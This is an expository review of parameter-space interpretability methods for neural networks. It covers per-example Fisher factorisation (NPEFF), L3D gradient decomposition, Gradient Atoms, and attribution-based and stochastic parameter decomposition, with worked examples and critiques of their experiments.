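The eigenvectors in the earlier sections all come from matrices that average over examples, and averaging can give two networks with different mechanisms the same matrix. *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2026) keeps a separate Fisher matrix for every example. Its method, NPEFF, then searches for parameter directions that many examples share. Matena and Raffel first posted the paper in 2023 and have revised it heavily since. The figures below come from the 2026 revision, except for a few from an earlier draft, *Uncovering Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*.

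### One matrix per example

For an input x, the per-example Fisher matrix is

F(x) = Σ p(y|x) g_y g_yᵀ,

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y, and g_y is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. A small weight change δ shifts the predictions on x by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀF(x)δ, so F(x) describes which weight changes matter on that one input. The average of F(x) over inputs is the ordinary Fisher matrix.

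A single F(x) is much simpler than the average. As with the class outliers in image classifiers, r possible outputs allow at most r − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. With two outputs, such as "positive" and "negative", there is at most one. Let p be the probability of "positive" and s its score minus the score of "negative". Then

F(x) = p(1 − p) ∇s ∇sᵀ,

where ∇s is the gradient of s. Each example therefore singles out one parameter direction, ∇s, along which the balance between the two answers shifts fastest.

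Matena and Raffel scale each F(x) so that the sum of its squared entries is the same across examples. In the two-output case, this removes the factor p(1 − p), which let a few uncertain images dominate the trial of the pragmascope idea.

### Non-negative factors

NPEFF approximates all of these matrices with one shared set of directions h₁, h₂, …, h_C:

F(x) ≈ Σ W_j(x) h_j h_jᵀ, with every W_j(x) ≥ 0.

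All examples share the same directions, but each has its own coefficients W_j(x). A component is one direction and its coefficients, and its top examples are those with the largest coefficients. The researcher chooses the number of components, C. Unlike eigenvectors, the directions don't have to be perpendicular.

The network with two mechanisms from the section on toy networks shows why this matters. Its gradient is u on half the inputs and v on the rest, the two have a dot product of 0.2, and the eigenvectors of the averaged matrix are u + v and u − v. If NPEFF used these eigenvectors as its components, the best coefficients would be the same for both kinds of input, 0.6 and 0.4, and the approximation would miss 48% of the squared size of every matrix. The only pair of directions that gives zero error is u and v, with coefficients of 1 and 0 on one kind of input and 0 and 1 on the other.

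The condition W ≥ 0 becomes important when there are more components. If coefficients can have either sign, the matrices hhᵀ from any three different directions in a plane can be combined to give every symmetric 2×2 matrix. Any three directions would then fit perfectly, so we would learn nothing about the network from a good fit. With non-negative coefficients, nothing can cancel, so uuᵀ can be fitted perfectly only if u is one of the components. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) applies a related idea to activations, with a factorisation that restricts the sign of only one of its two factors.

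The approximation works less well when several mechanisms affect the same answer. If u and v both contribute to the score difference s on some input, the gradient of s is u + v, and F(x) is proportional to (u + v)(u + v)ᵀ. The expanded product contains the cross terms uvᵀ + vuᵀ, which no non-negative sum of uuᵀ and vvᵀ can produce. For perpendicular mechanisms of equal strength, the cross terms make up half of the squared size of F(x). NPEFF must then either leave a large error or use an extra component for the combination u + v. Decomposing the gradients themselves, as L3D does, would avoid the cross terms.

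The algorithm finds the directions and coefficients as follows:

1. Start with random directions and random coefficients.
2. For 1,000 steps, improve only the directions, using gradient descent on the squared error of the approximation.
3. For another 3,000 steps, alternate between coefficients and directions. To update a coefficient W_j(x), multiply it by N/D. Here N = h_jᵀF(x)h_j is the curvature of the true matrix along h_j, and D = Σ W_k(x)(h_k · h_j)² is the curvature of the current approximation along h_j.

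A coefficient grows if the approximation has too little curvature along its direction and shrinks if it has too much, but it never becomes negative. Suppose the components are already u and v, the matrix is uuᵀ, and both coefficients start at 0.5. N is 1 for u and 0.04 for v, and D is 0.52 for both, so one update changes the coefficients to 0.96 and 0.04. The 1,000 steps at the start are necessary because poor directions can drive coefficients to zero, and multiplying a zero coefficient can't make it grow again.

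### Compressing gradients and recovering directions

A gradient of a model with 360 million parameters has 360 million entries, and a task with ten outputs needs ten gradients per example. Matena and Raffel therefore compress every gradient with a random projection, to 8,192 numbers in one of their experiments. For each number, they divide the gradient into blocks of 256 entries, pick one entry at random from each block, and add up the chosen entries with random signs. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. The algorithm depends on the gradients only through these dot products, so it finds approximately the same coefficients as it would without compression.

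For trivia questions, the model can answer with any token in its vocabulary, so the method needs a second compression, which replaces the full set of outputs with a few random mixtures of them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the components from a run with 16 mixtures had a similarity of 0.79 to those from a run with 64. Two runs with 64 mixtures and different random seeds had a similarity of 0.88, so using only 16 loses some information.

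Each learned direction h_j is also a compressed list, and a huge number of different weight changes compress to the same list. Compressed sensing chooses a sparse one. It looks for the weight change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₁ + (1/2μ) ‖Aδ − h_j‖²,

where A is the random projection, ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of δ, and μ sets how closely Aδ must match h_j. The procedure assumes that a component involves only a small fraction of the weights. Matena and Raffel argue for this on the grounds that many weights in a large model consistently have insignificant gradients.

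The preference for sparse directions depends on the coordinate system, since a direction with few nonzero entries in one system can have many in another. The components that NPEFF learns also depend on the coordinates. For example, rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, and therefore the matrices that NPEFF fits. Using one matrix per example avoids the problems of averaging but doesn't remove this dependence on coordinates.

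For the perturbation test, the earlier draft removes the part of h_j that lies along other components' directions, except those very similar to h_j. In the two-mechanism network, a step along the unadjusted direction u changes the predictions on u's inputs 25 times as much as on v's, because KL divergence depends on the squared dot product, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for v's inputs. A step along the adjusted direction u − 0.2v still changes the predictions on u's inputs but, to this order, has no effect on v's.

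### Themes in the top examples

The main experiments use the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, a small open language model, on four tasks: judging whether snippets of film reviews are positive or negative, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, sorting requests to a digital assistant into 151 categories by purpose, and answering trivia questions. Matena and Raffel fit 512 or 2,048 components, depending on the task.

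Many components have clear themes. One trivia component responds to questions about how many sides, faces or edges a shape has, and another to questions about which motorway links two places. A film-review component covers complaints about running time.

To check such impressions, the researchers asked human judges whether groups of five examples from the Yahoo and trivia tasks shared a theme. Half the groups held a component's top examples and half held random ones. If "yes" and "maybe" both count as finding a theme, the judges found one in 78% of the component groups for one task and 90% for the other, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups.

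The top examples of most components are therefore interpretable. But random groups of examples are an easy control to beat. Similar questions have similar gradients, so even a random parameter direction might rank similar questions together. A stricter test would also show judges the top examples of random directions. This would be especially useful for the assistant task, where one component's top five examples are near-copies of a request to stop a bank account, so their shared theme may reflect only shared wording.

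Two case studies test components on more than their top examples. One component appears to detect praise for an actor or director in film reviews. The model classified all of its top 128 examples as positive, and 106 of them mention a person by name. When Matena and Raffel had Google's Gemini model rewrite these reviews as negative, the component's average coefficient fell from 0.192 to 0.014. Removing the names lowered it only to 0.094. The description is incomplete, however, because new reviews praising people such as Tarantino and Streep had a coefficient of zero.

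The other case is a Yahoo component for questions such as "What is your favorite Coldplay Song?" It still responded when Matena and Raffel replaced "favorite" with "least favorite", which makes sense because both questions have the same topic. It didn't respond to some questions without a qualifier like "Coldplay", including "What is your favorite song?" For each of those, one of two other components had the largest coefficient. This resembles the fault in sparse autoencoders where a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. A short label based on top examples can therefore miss conditions that the component depends on. Matena and Raffel also say they have not established which algorithm underlies any component.

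### Selectivity, and the comparison with singular vectors

The perturbation test moves the weights along a component's recovered direction and measures the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Across the four tasks, this divergence was 12 to 45 times as large on the component's top examples as on random examples. On the film reviews and assistant requests, the average size of the top examples' Fisher matrices before scaling was 0.72 to 0.95 times that for random examples, so the top examples were not simply more sensitive to all weight changes.

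These ratios are good evidence that the directions are selective, but they don't mean that a step affects only the intended examples. If 1% of examples use a component, and a step changes their predictions 20 times as much as the average, those examples account for only 20% of the total change. The earlier draft also reported the higher of the two ratios from stepping each way along h_j, which raises the figures somewhat.

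The draft also has related evidence from experiments on deliberate forgetting, which didn't use the recovered directions. Training SmolLM2 to forget its answer to one trivia question changed its predictions on other questions from the same component about 49 times as much as its predictions on random questions. The damage fell by more than half when some of those questions were added to the set whose answers the model was supposed to keep. The components therefore helped predict the side effects of training, though a simple search for similarly worded questions might have predicted many of them too.

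The most relevant comparison for eigenvectors uses the singular vectors of a matrix of gradients, with one row per example. On the same four tasks, steps along these vectors gave ratios of only about 2 to 6. Few of the vectors had top examples that agreed on a label. Matena and Raffel repeated the comparison on two tasks with GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI language model, and also included several other methods:

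| Method | Reviews: same prediction | Reviews: same correct label only | Reviews: perturbation ratio | Topics: same prediction | Topics: same correct label only | Topics: perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 67.0% | 16.0% | 37.0 | 16.9% | 4.3% | 34.4 |
| G-NPEFF | 67.0% | 16.0% | 37.0 | 95.1% | 0.2% | 30.6 |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.8 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 9.7 |
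| Singular vectors of gradients | 19.9% | 1.4% | 14.7 | 1.9% | 0.0% | 5.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 26.0% | 3.9% | – | 5.1% | 2.5% | – |

"Same prediction" is the share of components for which the model gave all the top examples the same answer. "Same correct label only" is the share whose top examples have the same correct answer but got different answers from the model. Matena and Raffel are particularly interested in the second kind, because it suggests a factor that favors the right answer but that other factors sometimes outweigh. They call such predictions polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes.

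The film-review percentages call for some caution because many of the snippets overlap with others from the same review. For example, the top five examples of one component include three versions of the phrase "a fascinating glimpse of urban life". Sixteen top examples with the same label may therefore include only a handful of independent cases.

G-NPEFF is a variant of NPEFF that takes less compute and uses only the gradient for the model's predicted answer. When there are two possible answers, the gradients for both lie along ∇s, so G-NPEFF uses the same matrices as NPEFF after scaling. This is why the two methods have identical figures for the reviews. With ten topics the methods differ, and almost all the components G-NPEFF finds are tied to a single prediction.

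Gradient clustering, an earlier method from other researchers, assigns each example to exactly one group according to its gradient. When the model uses several mechanisms on an example, the example still goes into the single group that best fits its whole gradient, so the group's average gradient mixes those mechanisms. This probably explains why the predictions within each group are so consistent, while steps along the groups' directions are much less selective.

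### How close the baseline is to Fisher eigenvectors

Let g(x) be the gradient of the log probability of the model's most likely answer for x. The singular vectors of the gradient matrix are the eigenvectors of Σ g(x)g(x)ᵀ. This sum resembles an averaged Fisher matrix, but it uses only the most likely answer for each x, while the Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model's predictions. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls the gradients for these sampled answers "would-be gradients", and estimates the Fisher matrix by repeatedly sampling an answer and computing the gradient for it.

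In an example with three classes, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the gradients of the class scores, g₁, g₂ and g₃, are again perpendicular with length 1. The gradient for the predicted class is 0.5g₁ − 0.25g₂ − 0.25g₃, which contrasts the first class with the other two. The true F(x) has an eigenvalue of 0.375 along this direction and another of 0.25 along g₂ − g₃, the contrast between the two less likely classes. This second direction accounts for 40% of the total curvature, but the predicted-class gradient has no component along it.

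With only two classes, the true Fisher matrix and the predicted-class version differ only in how much weight they give each example. The true Fisher matrix weights ∇s∇sᵀ by p(1 − p) and the predicted-class version by (1 − p)², where p is now the probability of the predicted class. For an example that the model classifies with 99% confidence, these weights are 0.0099 and 0.0001. Scaling all gradients to the same length would remove the difference.

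The singular vectors are therefore an imperfect substitute for Fisher eigenvectors, and on the topic task they use less information than NPEFF. Comparing them with G-NPEFF largely removes this problem, because both methods start from predicted-class gradients. G-NPEFF reached a ratio of 30.6 on the topic task and the singular vectors reached 5.4, so missing classes can't explain the gap. The decomposition is a more likely cause, because perpendicular vectors with coefficients of either sign can fit the gradients well while mixing mechanisms, as the eigenvectors u + v and u − v did in the toy network.

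The result is less one-sided for film reviews, where the singular vectors reached 14.7, more than gradient clustering and within the range that NPEFF achieved on SmolLM2. A small part of this is because their top examples were 1.24 times as sensitive as random ones. Singular vectors can evidently be fairly selective on some tasks. An average over hundreds of them may hide a few selective ones near the top of the spectrum, so plotting each vector's ratio against its singular value would help.

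The autoencoder row is weak evidence about which method finds better units, because counting agreement on labels favours methods that use output gradients. An autoencoder describes activations inside the network, where many useful features concern the input. In the earlier draft's experiments on another model, about 41% of autoencoder features in the second layer responded to particular groups of tokens, compared with about 8% in the eleventh.

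The comparison leaves out single neurons. One could rank examples by each neuron's activation, show the top ones to the same judges, and perturb the neuron's weights. Without this test, NPEFF's high ratios show an advantage over several other decompositions, but not over single neurons, which these methods are supposed to replace.

### In-context learning

Matena and Raffel also used the components to study in-context learning, in which a language model receives a few solved examples in its prompt. Earlier work had suggested that such examples often teach the model the form of a task more than its rules. In the draft's version of the experiment, a SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters classified film reviews with 66.1% accuracy when given no solved examples. The best of 50 prompts with six examples each raised accuracy to 87.5%.

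They then fitted NPEFF to the model without solved examples and kept the components for which at least 75% of the top examples had the same correct label. To classify a review, they summed its coefficients separately for the "positive" and "negative" components and chose the label with the larger total, which gave 87.6% accuracy. They conclude that, in this case, much of the gain from in-context learning comes from adapting to how the task is presented, because the model already had strategies that distinguish the two labels.

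The experiment shows that the model's sensitivities contain more information about the labels than its answers do, but the comparison with in-context learning is uneven. Labelling 512 components by their top 16 examples can use up to 8,192 correct labels, while the prompt contained six. The two methods agreed on 87.6% of reviews, more than the 78% expected if their errors were independent. The extra agreement could come from shared strategies or from some reviews being difficult for any classifier.

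### Splitting and stability

As the number of components increases, broad ones tend to split into narrower ones. Matena and Raffel tested this with 32 to 512 components, matching each component in a larger set to its closest counterpart in a smaller one. They then looked at counterparts whose top examples all had the same prediction. On film reviews, 85.9% of the matched components kept that prediction. Only 47.1% did on assistant requests, perhaps because 32 components are too few for each of 151 purposes to have its own direction, so a broad component may cover several.

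Splitting makes it hard to say how many units a network has. One component for "favourite" questions and several components for favourite songs, films and books can both be valid descriptions at different levels of detail. A larger set of components will also fit the Fisher matrices more closely, so comparing approximation errors doesn't show which level to use.

To measure stability, the researchers repeated the factorisation with five random seeds and paired the components to maximise their total similarity. With 512 components, the average cosine between paired directions was 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for assistant requests. The components' coefficients across examples were less stable, with cosines of 0.61 and 0.81. Smaller sets of components were more stable. With 32 components on film reviews, the average cosine was 0.93 for directions and 0.83 for coefficients.

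The high cosines between directions would be more informative if the appendix also gave cosines for unpaired components, because even unrelated components will have a high cosine if all gradients share a large common part. The coefficients determine a component's top examples, so their weaker agreement matters more for interpretation than the agreement between directions.

The components appear more stable across data in the earlier draft. The researchers learned components on one half of the film reviews and then computed coefficients on the other half. For 86.0% of the components whose top examples had shared a prediction, the top examples from the new reviews also shared one. For trivia, human judges found similar themes in 78% of pairs of old and new top examples from the same component, compared with 15% of pairs from different components. None of these experiments compares separately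 trained copies of a network, so they don't show whether the components reflect the task or chance effects of one training run.

Computing F(x) is slow. On a single graphics card, it takes 3.5 seconds for one Yahoo question with the 360-million-parameter model, compared with 0.013 seconds for recording activations. For 100,000 questions, that is about four days instead of 22 minutes, although several machines can share the work. The largest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave similar results on film reviews, but on Yahoo topics only 1.4% of its NPEFF components had top examples that shared a correct label without sharing a prediction. All four tasks require a label or the start of a short answer, so it is unknown what components NPEFF would find in a model writing ordinary text.

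## Sparse directions learned from loss gradients

When two mechanisms affect the same answer, NPEFF's matrices contain cross terms, which gradients don't have. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decompose the gradients instead. Their method, L3D, learns parameter directions, which they call subnetworks, so that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient on any one input.

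### Comparing the outputs of two inputs

L3D needs a quantity whose gradient shows which weights matter on an input x. The behavioural loss from the section on flat directions won't do, because its gradient at the trained weights is always zero. L3D instead picks a second input at random and uses its output y_r as a fixed reference. It then takes the gradient of a divergence between f(x) and y_r. For squared error, this gradient is

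2Jᵀ(f(x) − y_r),

where each row of J is the gradient of one output. The gradient therefore gives most weight to the outputs on which the two inputs differ.

Chrisman and colleagues also considered a uniform reference and the average output. They worried that a uniform reference would favour directions that affect unusually high or low outputs, and that an average might not resemble any real output. In early tests on toy models, all three choices gave reasonable results.

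A random reference makes the gradient depend on the other inputs in the dataset. Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for ship. If the divergence is KL(y_r || p), its gradient with respect to the class scores is p − y_r. For a reference with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the parameter gradient is 0.7(g_cat − g_dog), where g_cat and g_dog are the parameter gradients of the cat and dog scores. For a reference with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is 0.7(g_cat − g_ship). If g_cat, g_dog and g_ship are perpendicular and equally long, the two resulting gradients are 60 degrees apart. L3D can learn both directions because, unlike eigenvectors, its directions don't have to be perpendicular.

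Confident predictions can also contribute more than they do in the Fisher matrix. If there are two classes and the network is 99% confident in one for the image and 99% confident in the other for the reference, the slope is 0.98, so the image contributes a large gradient. With the distributions in the opposite order, KL(p || y_r), the slope is only 0.09.

### Rebuilding a gradient from a few directions

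The design is that of a sparse autoencoder, with gradients in place of activations:

1. Multiply the gradient by the encoder, a matrix with one row per direction. This gives one coefficient per direction.
2. Keep the coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. L3D keeps the top 10% across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more directions than others.
3. Multiply the remaining coefficients by the decoder, whose columns are the learned directions, each of length 1. The result is the rebuilt gradient.
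4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the error, which is the length of the missing part divided by the length of the original gradient.

The network with two mechanisms from the section on toy networks shows what the selection in step 2 adds. Its gradient is u on half the inputs and v on the rest, and u and v have a dot product of 0.2. If L3D learns u and v and keeps one coefficient per input, it rebuilds every gradient exactly. If the directions are instead the eigenvectors u + v and u − v, keeping one coefficient leaves an error of 63%. Keeping both removes the error, but then every input uses both directions. The other network in that section has gradient u + v on some inputs and u − v on others, so one coefficient is enough with the directions u + v and u − v, but not with u and v. L3D can therefore distinguish the two networks even though they have the same Fisher matrix.

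The encoder has to be separate from the decoder because the directions overlap. On an input that uses both mechanisms, the gradient is u + v, and its dot products with u and v are both 1.2. Using those as coefficients would make the rebuilt gradient 20% too long. An encoder with rows (u − 0.2v)/0.96 and (v − 0.2u)/0.96 gives the correct coefficients, 1 and 1.

A full parameter direction takes up as much memory as the weights it covers, so L3D stores each one in a low-rank form called a Tucker decomposition. For a 250 × 250 weight matrix, it can use a 250 × 25 matrix, a 25 × 25 core and a 25 × 250 matrix, which together hold 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500. Chrisman and colleagues also expect a circuit used on few inputs to have a lower rank than the whole network, because it handles fewer features.

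### Four toy networks

The first test of L3D used the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions. L3D learned five directions, each containing the weights that encode and decode one feature. These weights were almost perfectly parallel to the network's own weights for that feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active at once. Eigenvectors would probably have mixed the features, because all five are equally common and so their eigenvalues would be nearly equal.

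The mechanisms in this network use separate weights, so the test doesn't show whether L3D can handle overlap. The second network, designed to test overlap, had ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs. Each output was a different weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients chosen at random between 0 and 3, and all the inputs shared the weights that lead to the outputs. L3D still found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. Multiplying a direction's weights along the path from its input to each output gives an estimate of the coefficients, up to a scale factor. These estimates matched the true coefficients with r² = 0.92. Some of the mismatch may come from the network itself, because a linear map through five hidden neurons can't exactly reproduce a random 10 × 10 table of coefficients.

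In the third network, 30 inputs came in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group were always on or off together. Chrisman and colleagues expected six mechanisms of rank 5. They gave L3D eight directions because training often got stuck without spare ones. In the version they show, which used directions of rank 3, six directions matched the six groups and two were dead, meaning that L3D never selected them. Directions of rank 1 rebuilt the gradients almost as well as directions of rank 5, so a good fit doesn't reveal the rank of the underlying mechanism. A likely reason for the close fit is that the gradient of a weight matrix on a single input is a rank-1 product of activations and output signals, as in K-FAC.

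The last network had four hidden layers of ten neurons and squared each of its five inputs. L3D again found one direction per input, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to the 10% setting, which with five directions allows an average of only half a direction per input. The setting can't fully explain the error, because the first network had the same setting, number of directions and input sparsity, but an error of 19%. The extra layers probably make the gradients harder to fit.

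They then varied the number of directions. With three directions, L3D covered only three of the five inputs. With 10 and 15, the error fell and a few more directions were dead. But under the 10% rule, 15 directions allow three times as many coefficients per input as five do, so the extra coefficients might explain the improvement.

### How far the weights can move

L3D learns its directions from gradients, which describe the effects of only very small weight changes. To test larger changes, Chrisman and colleagues added increasing multiples of a direction to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed on 1,000 inputs.

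In the toy model of superposition, a step along one parameter direction mainly changed the outputs on inputs where that direction's feature was active. It also slightly changed the outputs on inputs with interfering features. A large enough step completely switched off the network's handling of the direction's own feature.

The squaring network was a harder test because its outputs depend on the weights in a more complicated way. Small and moderate steps changed the intended output and had little effect on the others. Large enough steps also changed the other outputs, but much less than the intended one. Chrisman and colleagues show this in plots but don't give the distance at which the other outputs start to change.

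Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights along two directions at once. Each intended output depended mostly on movement along its own direction, so the directions act almost independently in this network. But they don't add up to the network's weights, so switching a mechanism off requires searching for the right step size instead of subtracting a known part. They acknowledge that this is less straightforward in networks with more complicated losses.

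### A story model and an image network

The larger tests used one attention block from the middle of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, and one convolutional block of MobileNetV3-Small, an image classifier. L3D learned 100 directions for each block, using 10,000 short texts for the language model and 10,000 images for the classifier. Chrisman and colleagues describe the results as mainly qualitative and say they did little tuning.

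For the story model, the error was 40%. To interpret a direction, they ranked 10,000 new texts by the size of its coefficient, averaged over ten reference outputs, and listed the next tokens it would affect most. They display ten directions, which they call "cherry-picked". Three of these are:

- A direction whose top five texts all end in "Thank". The token it affects most is "you".
- A direction for set phrases. Its top texts include "Tom shook his", where it affects "head", and "look at each", where it affects "other".
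- A direction whose top texts all end in "the". It affects "hospital" after "They went to the", "phone" after "the old lady talked on the" and "ball" after "Tim threw the".

All three directions are interpretable, but the "Thank" direction might respond only to the last word. The second could be a general mechanism for completing phrases or a mixture of two narrow mechanisms. The third is the most interesting because the affected word depends on the earlier verb, and the model uses attention to bring in information from earlier words.

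Some directions in the full list are less clear. The top texts for one end in "The plant had green" and "helped other", and have no evident theme. Chrisman and colleagues judge that most of the directions correspond to something interpretable, such as word pairs, points of grammar or earlier subjects. Their evidence is weaker than that of Matena and Raffel, who had human judges compare top examples with random ones. As with NPEFF, a comparison with random directions would be a useful control.

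The image network had a lower error, 23%, but 40% of its directions were dead and many of the others were harder to interpret. Some seemed to respond to animal faces, colours or backgrounds. The better fit to the gradients didn't make the directions easier to interpret, although the two networks are too different for a strict comparison. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that some directions respond to shapes that aren't obvious from whole images, and suggest checking which pixels matter.

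The perturbation tests didn't cover either of these networks. The lists of affected tokens and image classes come from slopes at the trained weights, so they show what an infinitesimal step would do.

### When slopes mislead

Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that slopes work so well. They point to two other methods that extrapolate successfully from local information. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and steering vectors change a model's behaviour even when researchers add more than the original difference in activations. They suspect that both work because large networks have many more weights than they need, which leaves wide regions where the loss changes little. They warn that a different training method might remove this property.

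*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradients through a saturated attention softmax tend to underestimate the effect of removing something. Suppose an attention head gives two words scores of 5 and 0, so the first word has a weight of 0.993. The slope of this weight with respect to the first score is 0.0066, so a linear estimate of the effect of lowering that score to 0 is a reduction of 0.033. The true reduction is 0.493, about 15 times as much. L3D could therefore give a small coefficient to a direction that strongly affects that head, and the block it decomposed in the story model was an attention block.

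Gradients can also miss a mechanism. In the network y = abx from the section on flat directions, the gradients with respect to a and b are both zero at a = b = 0, so L3D would find nothing there, even though raising both weights changes the output.

Chrisman and colleagues hope that random references will average out such irregularities, but changing the reference only changes how much weight each output's gradient receives. Every gradient is still computed at the same point in weight space, so no choice of reference can show how the network behaves further from that point. Computing gradients at several points along a learned direction would test this more directly.

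### Later work

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) later tested a similar method with large steps in a bigger model. Rosser fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instructions with answers, training only 2.2 million added weights. Rosser doesn't cite L3D, and computed the gradient of the training loss on each answer, with no random reference. A sparse decomposition of these gradients then found 500 shared directions, or atoms.

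Before the decomposition, Rosser writes each gradient in terms of the leading eigenvectors of an approximate Fisher matrix and divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue (plus a small constant). A step of length 1 then changes the loss by about the same amount in any direction, so a few high-curvature directions can't dominate the fit. The sparse decomposition then finds its directions in these eigenvector coordinates. Rosser keeps only 50 eigenvectors for each of 136 matrices, which may discard the low-curvature directions where Merullo and colleagues found facts and memorised text.

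Rosser measures whether an atom has a consistent meaning by averaging the cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 documents. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. Those five correspond to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Rosser considers most of the rest to be noise or overly broad mixtures.

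Moving the weights along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. The effect grew steadily with the size of the step. For the yes-or-no atom, the corresponding share rose only from 39% to 51%, and at large steps the model stopped producing coherent text.

However, the bulleted-list result is poor evidence that the direction is selective. About 60 of the 100 test questions naturally suited a list, and about 40 were neutral controls. If 94 answers contained lists, at least 34 or so of them answered control questions. The direction clearly affects a recognisable behaviour, but a step that large produces lists in almost every answer.

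In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) say the main difference between L3D and methods that split the weights themselves is that L3D reconstructs gradients, while the other methods reconstruct weights. They extend the weight-based approach. Bushnaq and Sharkey also turned to this approach in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, written with Dan Braun. On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the components found by their method matched the network's vectors with an average cosine similarity of 1.000.

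*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also criticises an earlier weight-splitting method for relying on gradients to judge what matters, and for requiring researchers to decide in advance how many parts each input uses, a number nobody knows for a real network. L3D shares both choices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests using gradients later instead, after splitting the weights into interpretable components. Researchers would then express each training gradient as a combination of those components to see what the network learns from that training step.

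## Weights written as a sum of components, and a test of Fisher geometry for grouping them

L3D's directions don't add up to the network's weights, so a researcher can't switch off a mechanism by subtracting one. Parameter decomposition requires that they do. It writes the weights θ as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each P has one entry for every weight, and it looks for a sum in which the network needs only a few components on any one input. Curvature plays no part in the choice. An eigenvalue measures the effect of a tiny step along a direction, while parameter decomposition asks what happens when one removes a component, which is a step of known length.

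In the network that stores three colours in two dimensions, for example, the weight matrix W is the sum of three components, which are the colour mechanisms from the section on toy networks. When only red is on, removing all or half of the green component doesn't change the output. A singular value decomposition can't find these three components because W has rank 2, so the decomposition returns only two.

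Removing components also avoids part of the objection from coordinates. For the neuron v·ReLU(wx) discussed earlier, halving w halves the output both at w = v = 1 and at w = 10, v = 0.1, although the stiff eigenvectors at those two settings are very different. Rescaling a neuron rescales its part of every component equally, so removing any component has the same effect before and after the rescaling.

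### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They start from the principle that the best description is the shortest accurate one. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but longer than necessary. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. They argue that a single vector in parameter space would still hold this fact, and that removing the vector would change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

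APD learns its components by minimising three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's weights.
- The minimality loss makes a few components do the work. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to each output. It keeps the top k, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference from the original output.
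- The simplicity loss penalises the singular values of the active components' matrices in a way that pushes most of them to zero. Components then have low rank and occupy few layers. Without this loss, the whole network could count as one component.

On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were only about 89% of the correct length. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity loss shrinks the components and that the minimality loss pushes them to include small amounts of other mechanisms.

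A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and only 50 MLP neurons, trained to compute x + ReLU(x) for every input. There are too few neurons for each input to have its own, but APD still found a component for each of the 100 inputs. To check these components, the team repeatedly removed half of them. The output hardly changed when the components for the active inputs stayed, and the error rose sharply when they were removed. Some components also partly computed the function for a second input. APD gave similar results, with more of these imperfections, when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

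APD was impractical for larger networks because every component is as large as the network itself. For a model with 67 million parameters, 100 components would take 6.7 billion numbers. APD also shared two weaknesses with L3D: researchers had to choose k in advance, and both methods used gradients to judge which components were important. The results depended heavily on k.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

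*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) addresses all three problems. To save memory, it splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices uvᵀ, which it calls subcomponents. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a full component takes 2.4 million numbers and a subcomponent takes 3,840. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so SPD can represent overlapping mechanisms like the three colours.

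In place of k and the gradients, SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on every input. One can remove any fraction of the subcomponent up to 1 − g without changing the output. That is all of it when g = 0, up to 5% when g = 0.95, and none when g = 1. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict these values. At each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, then runs the network with the resulting weights.

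SPD has three losses besides the faithfulness loss. The first penalises differences between this masked network's output and the original output. The second does the same while masking only one layer at a time, which reduces noise. The third penalises large values of g, which keeps the auxiliary networks from marking every subcomponent as important. The first two losses keep the auxiliary networks from marking too many subcomponents as unimportant.

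The random amounts matter because pieces can cancel. Suppose a decomposition writes a weight of 1 as 1 + 5 − 5. Removing the last two pieces together leaves the weight at 1, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would not detect the cancellation. But removing only the −5 changes the weight to 6. Random masks will include cases close to this one, so SPD must either count both pieces as important or find a decomposition without them.

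On the five-feature toy model, SPD's pieces were 99% of the correct length. SPD also succeeded on a variant that APD couldn't handle, in which an extra matrix in the middle passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. It found five pieces for the features and two for the extra matrix, although it could have used many more.

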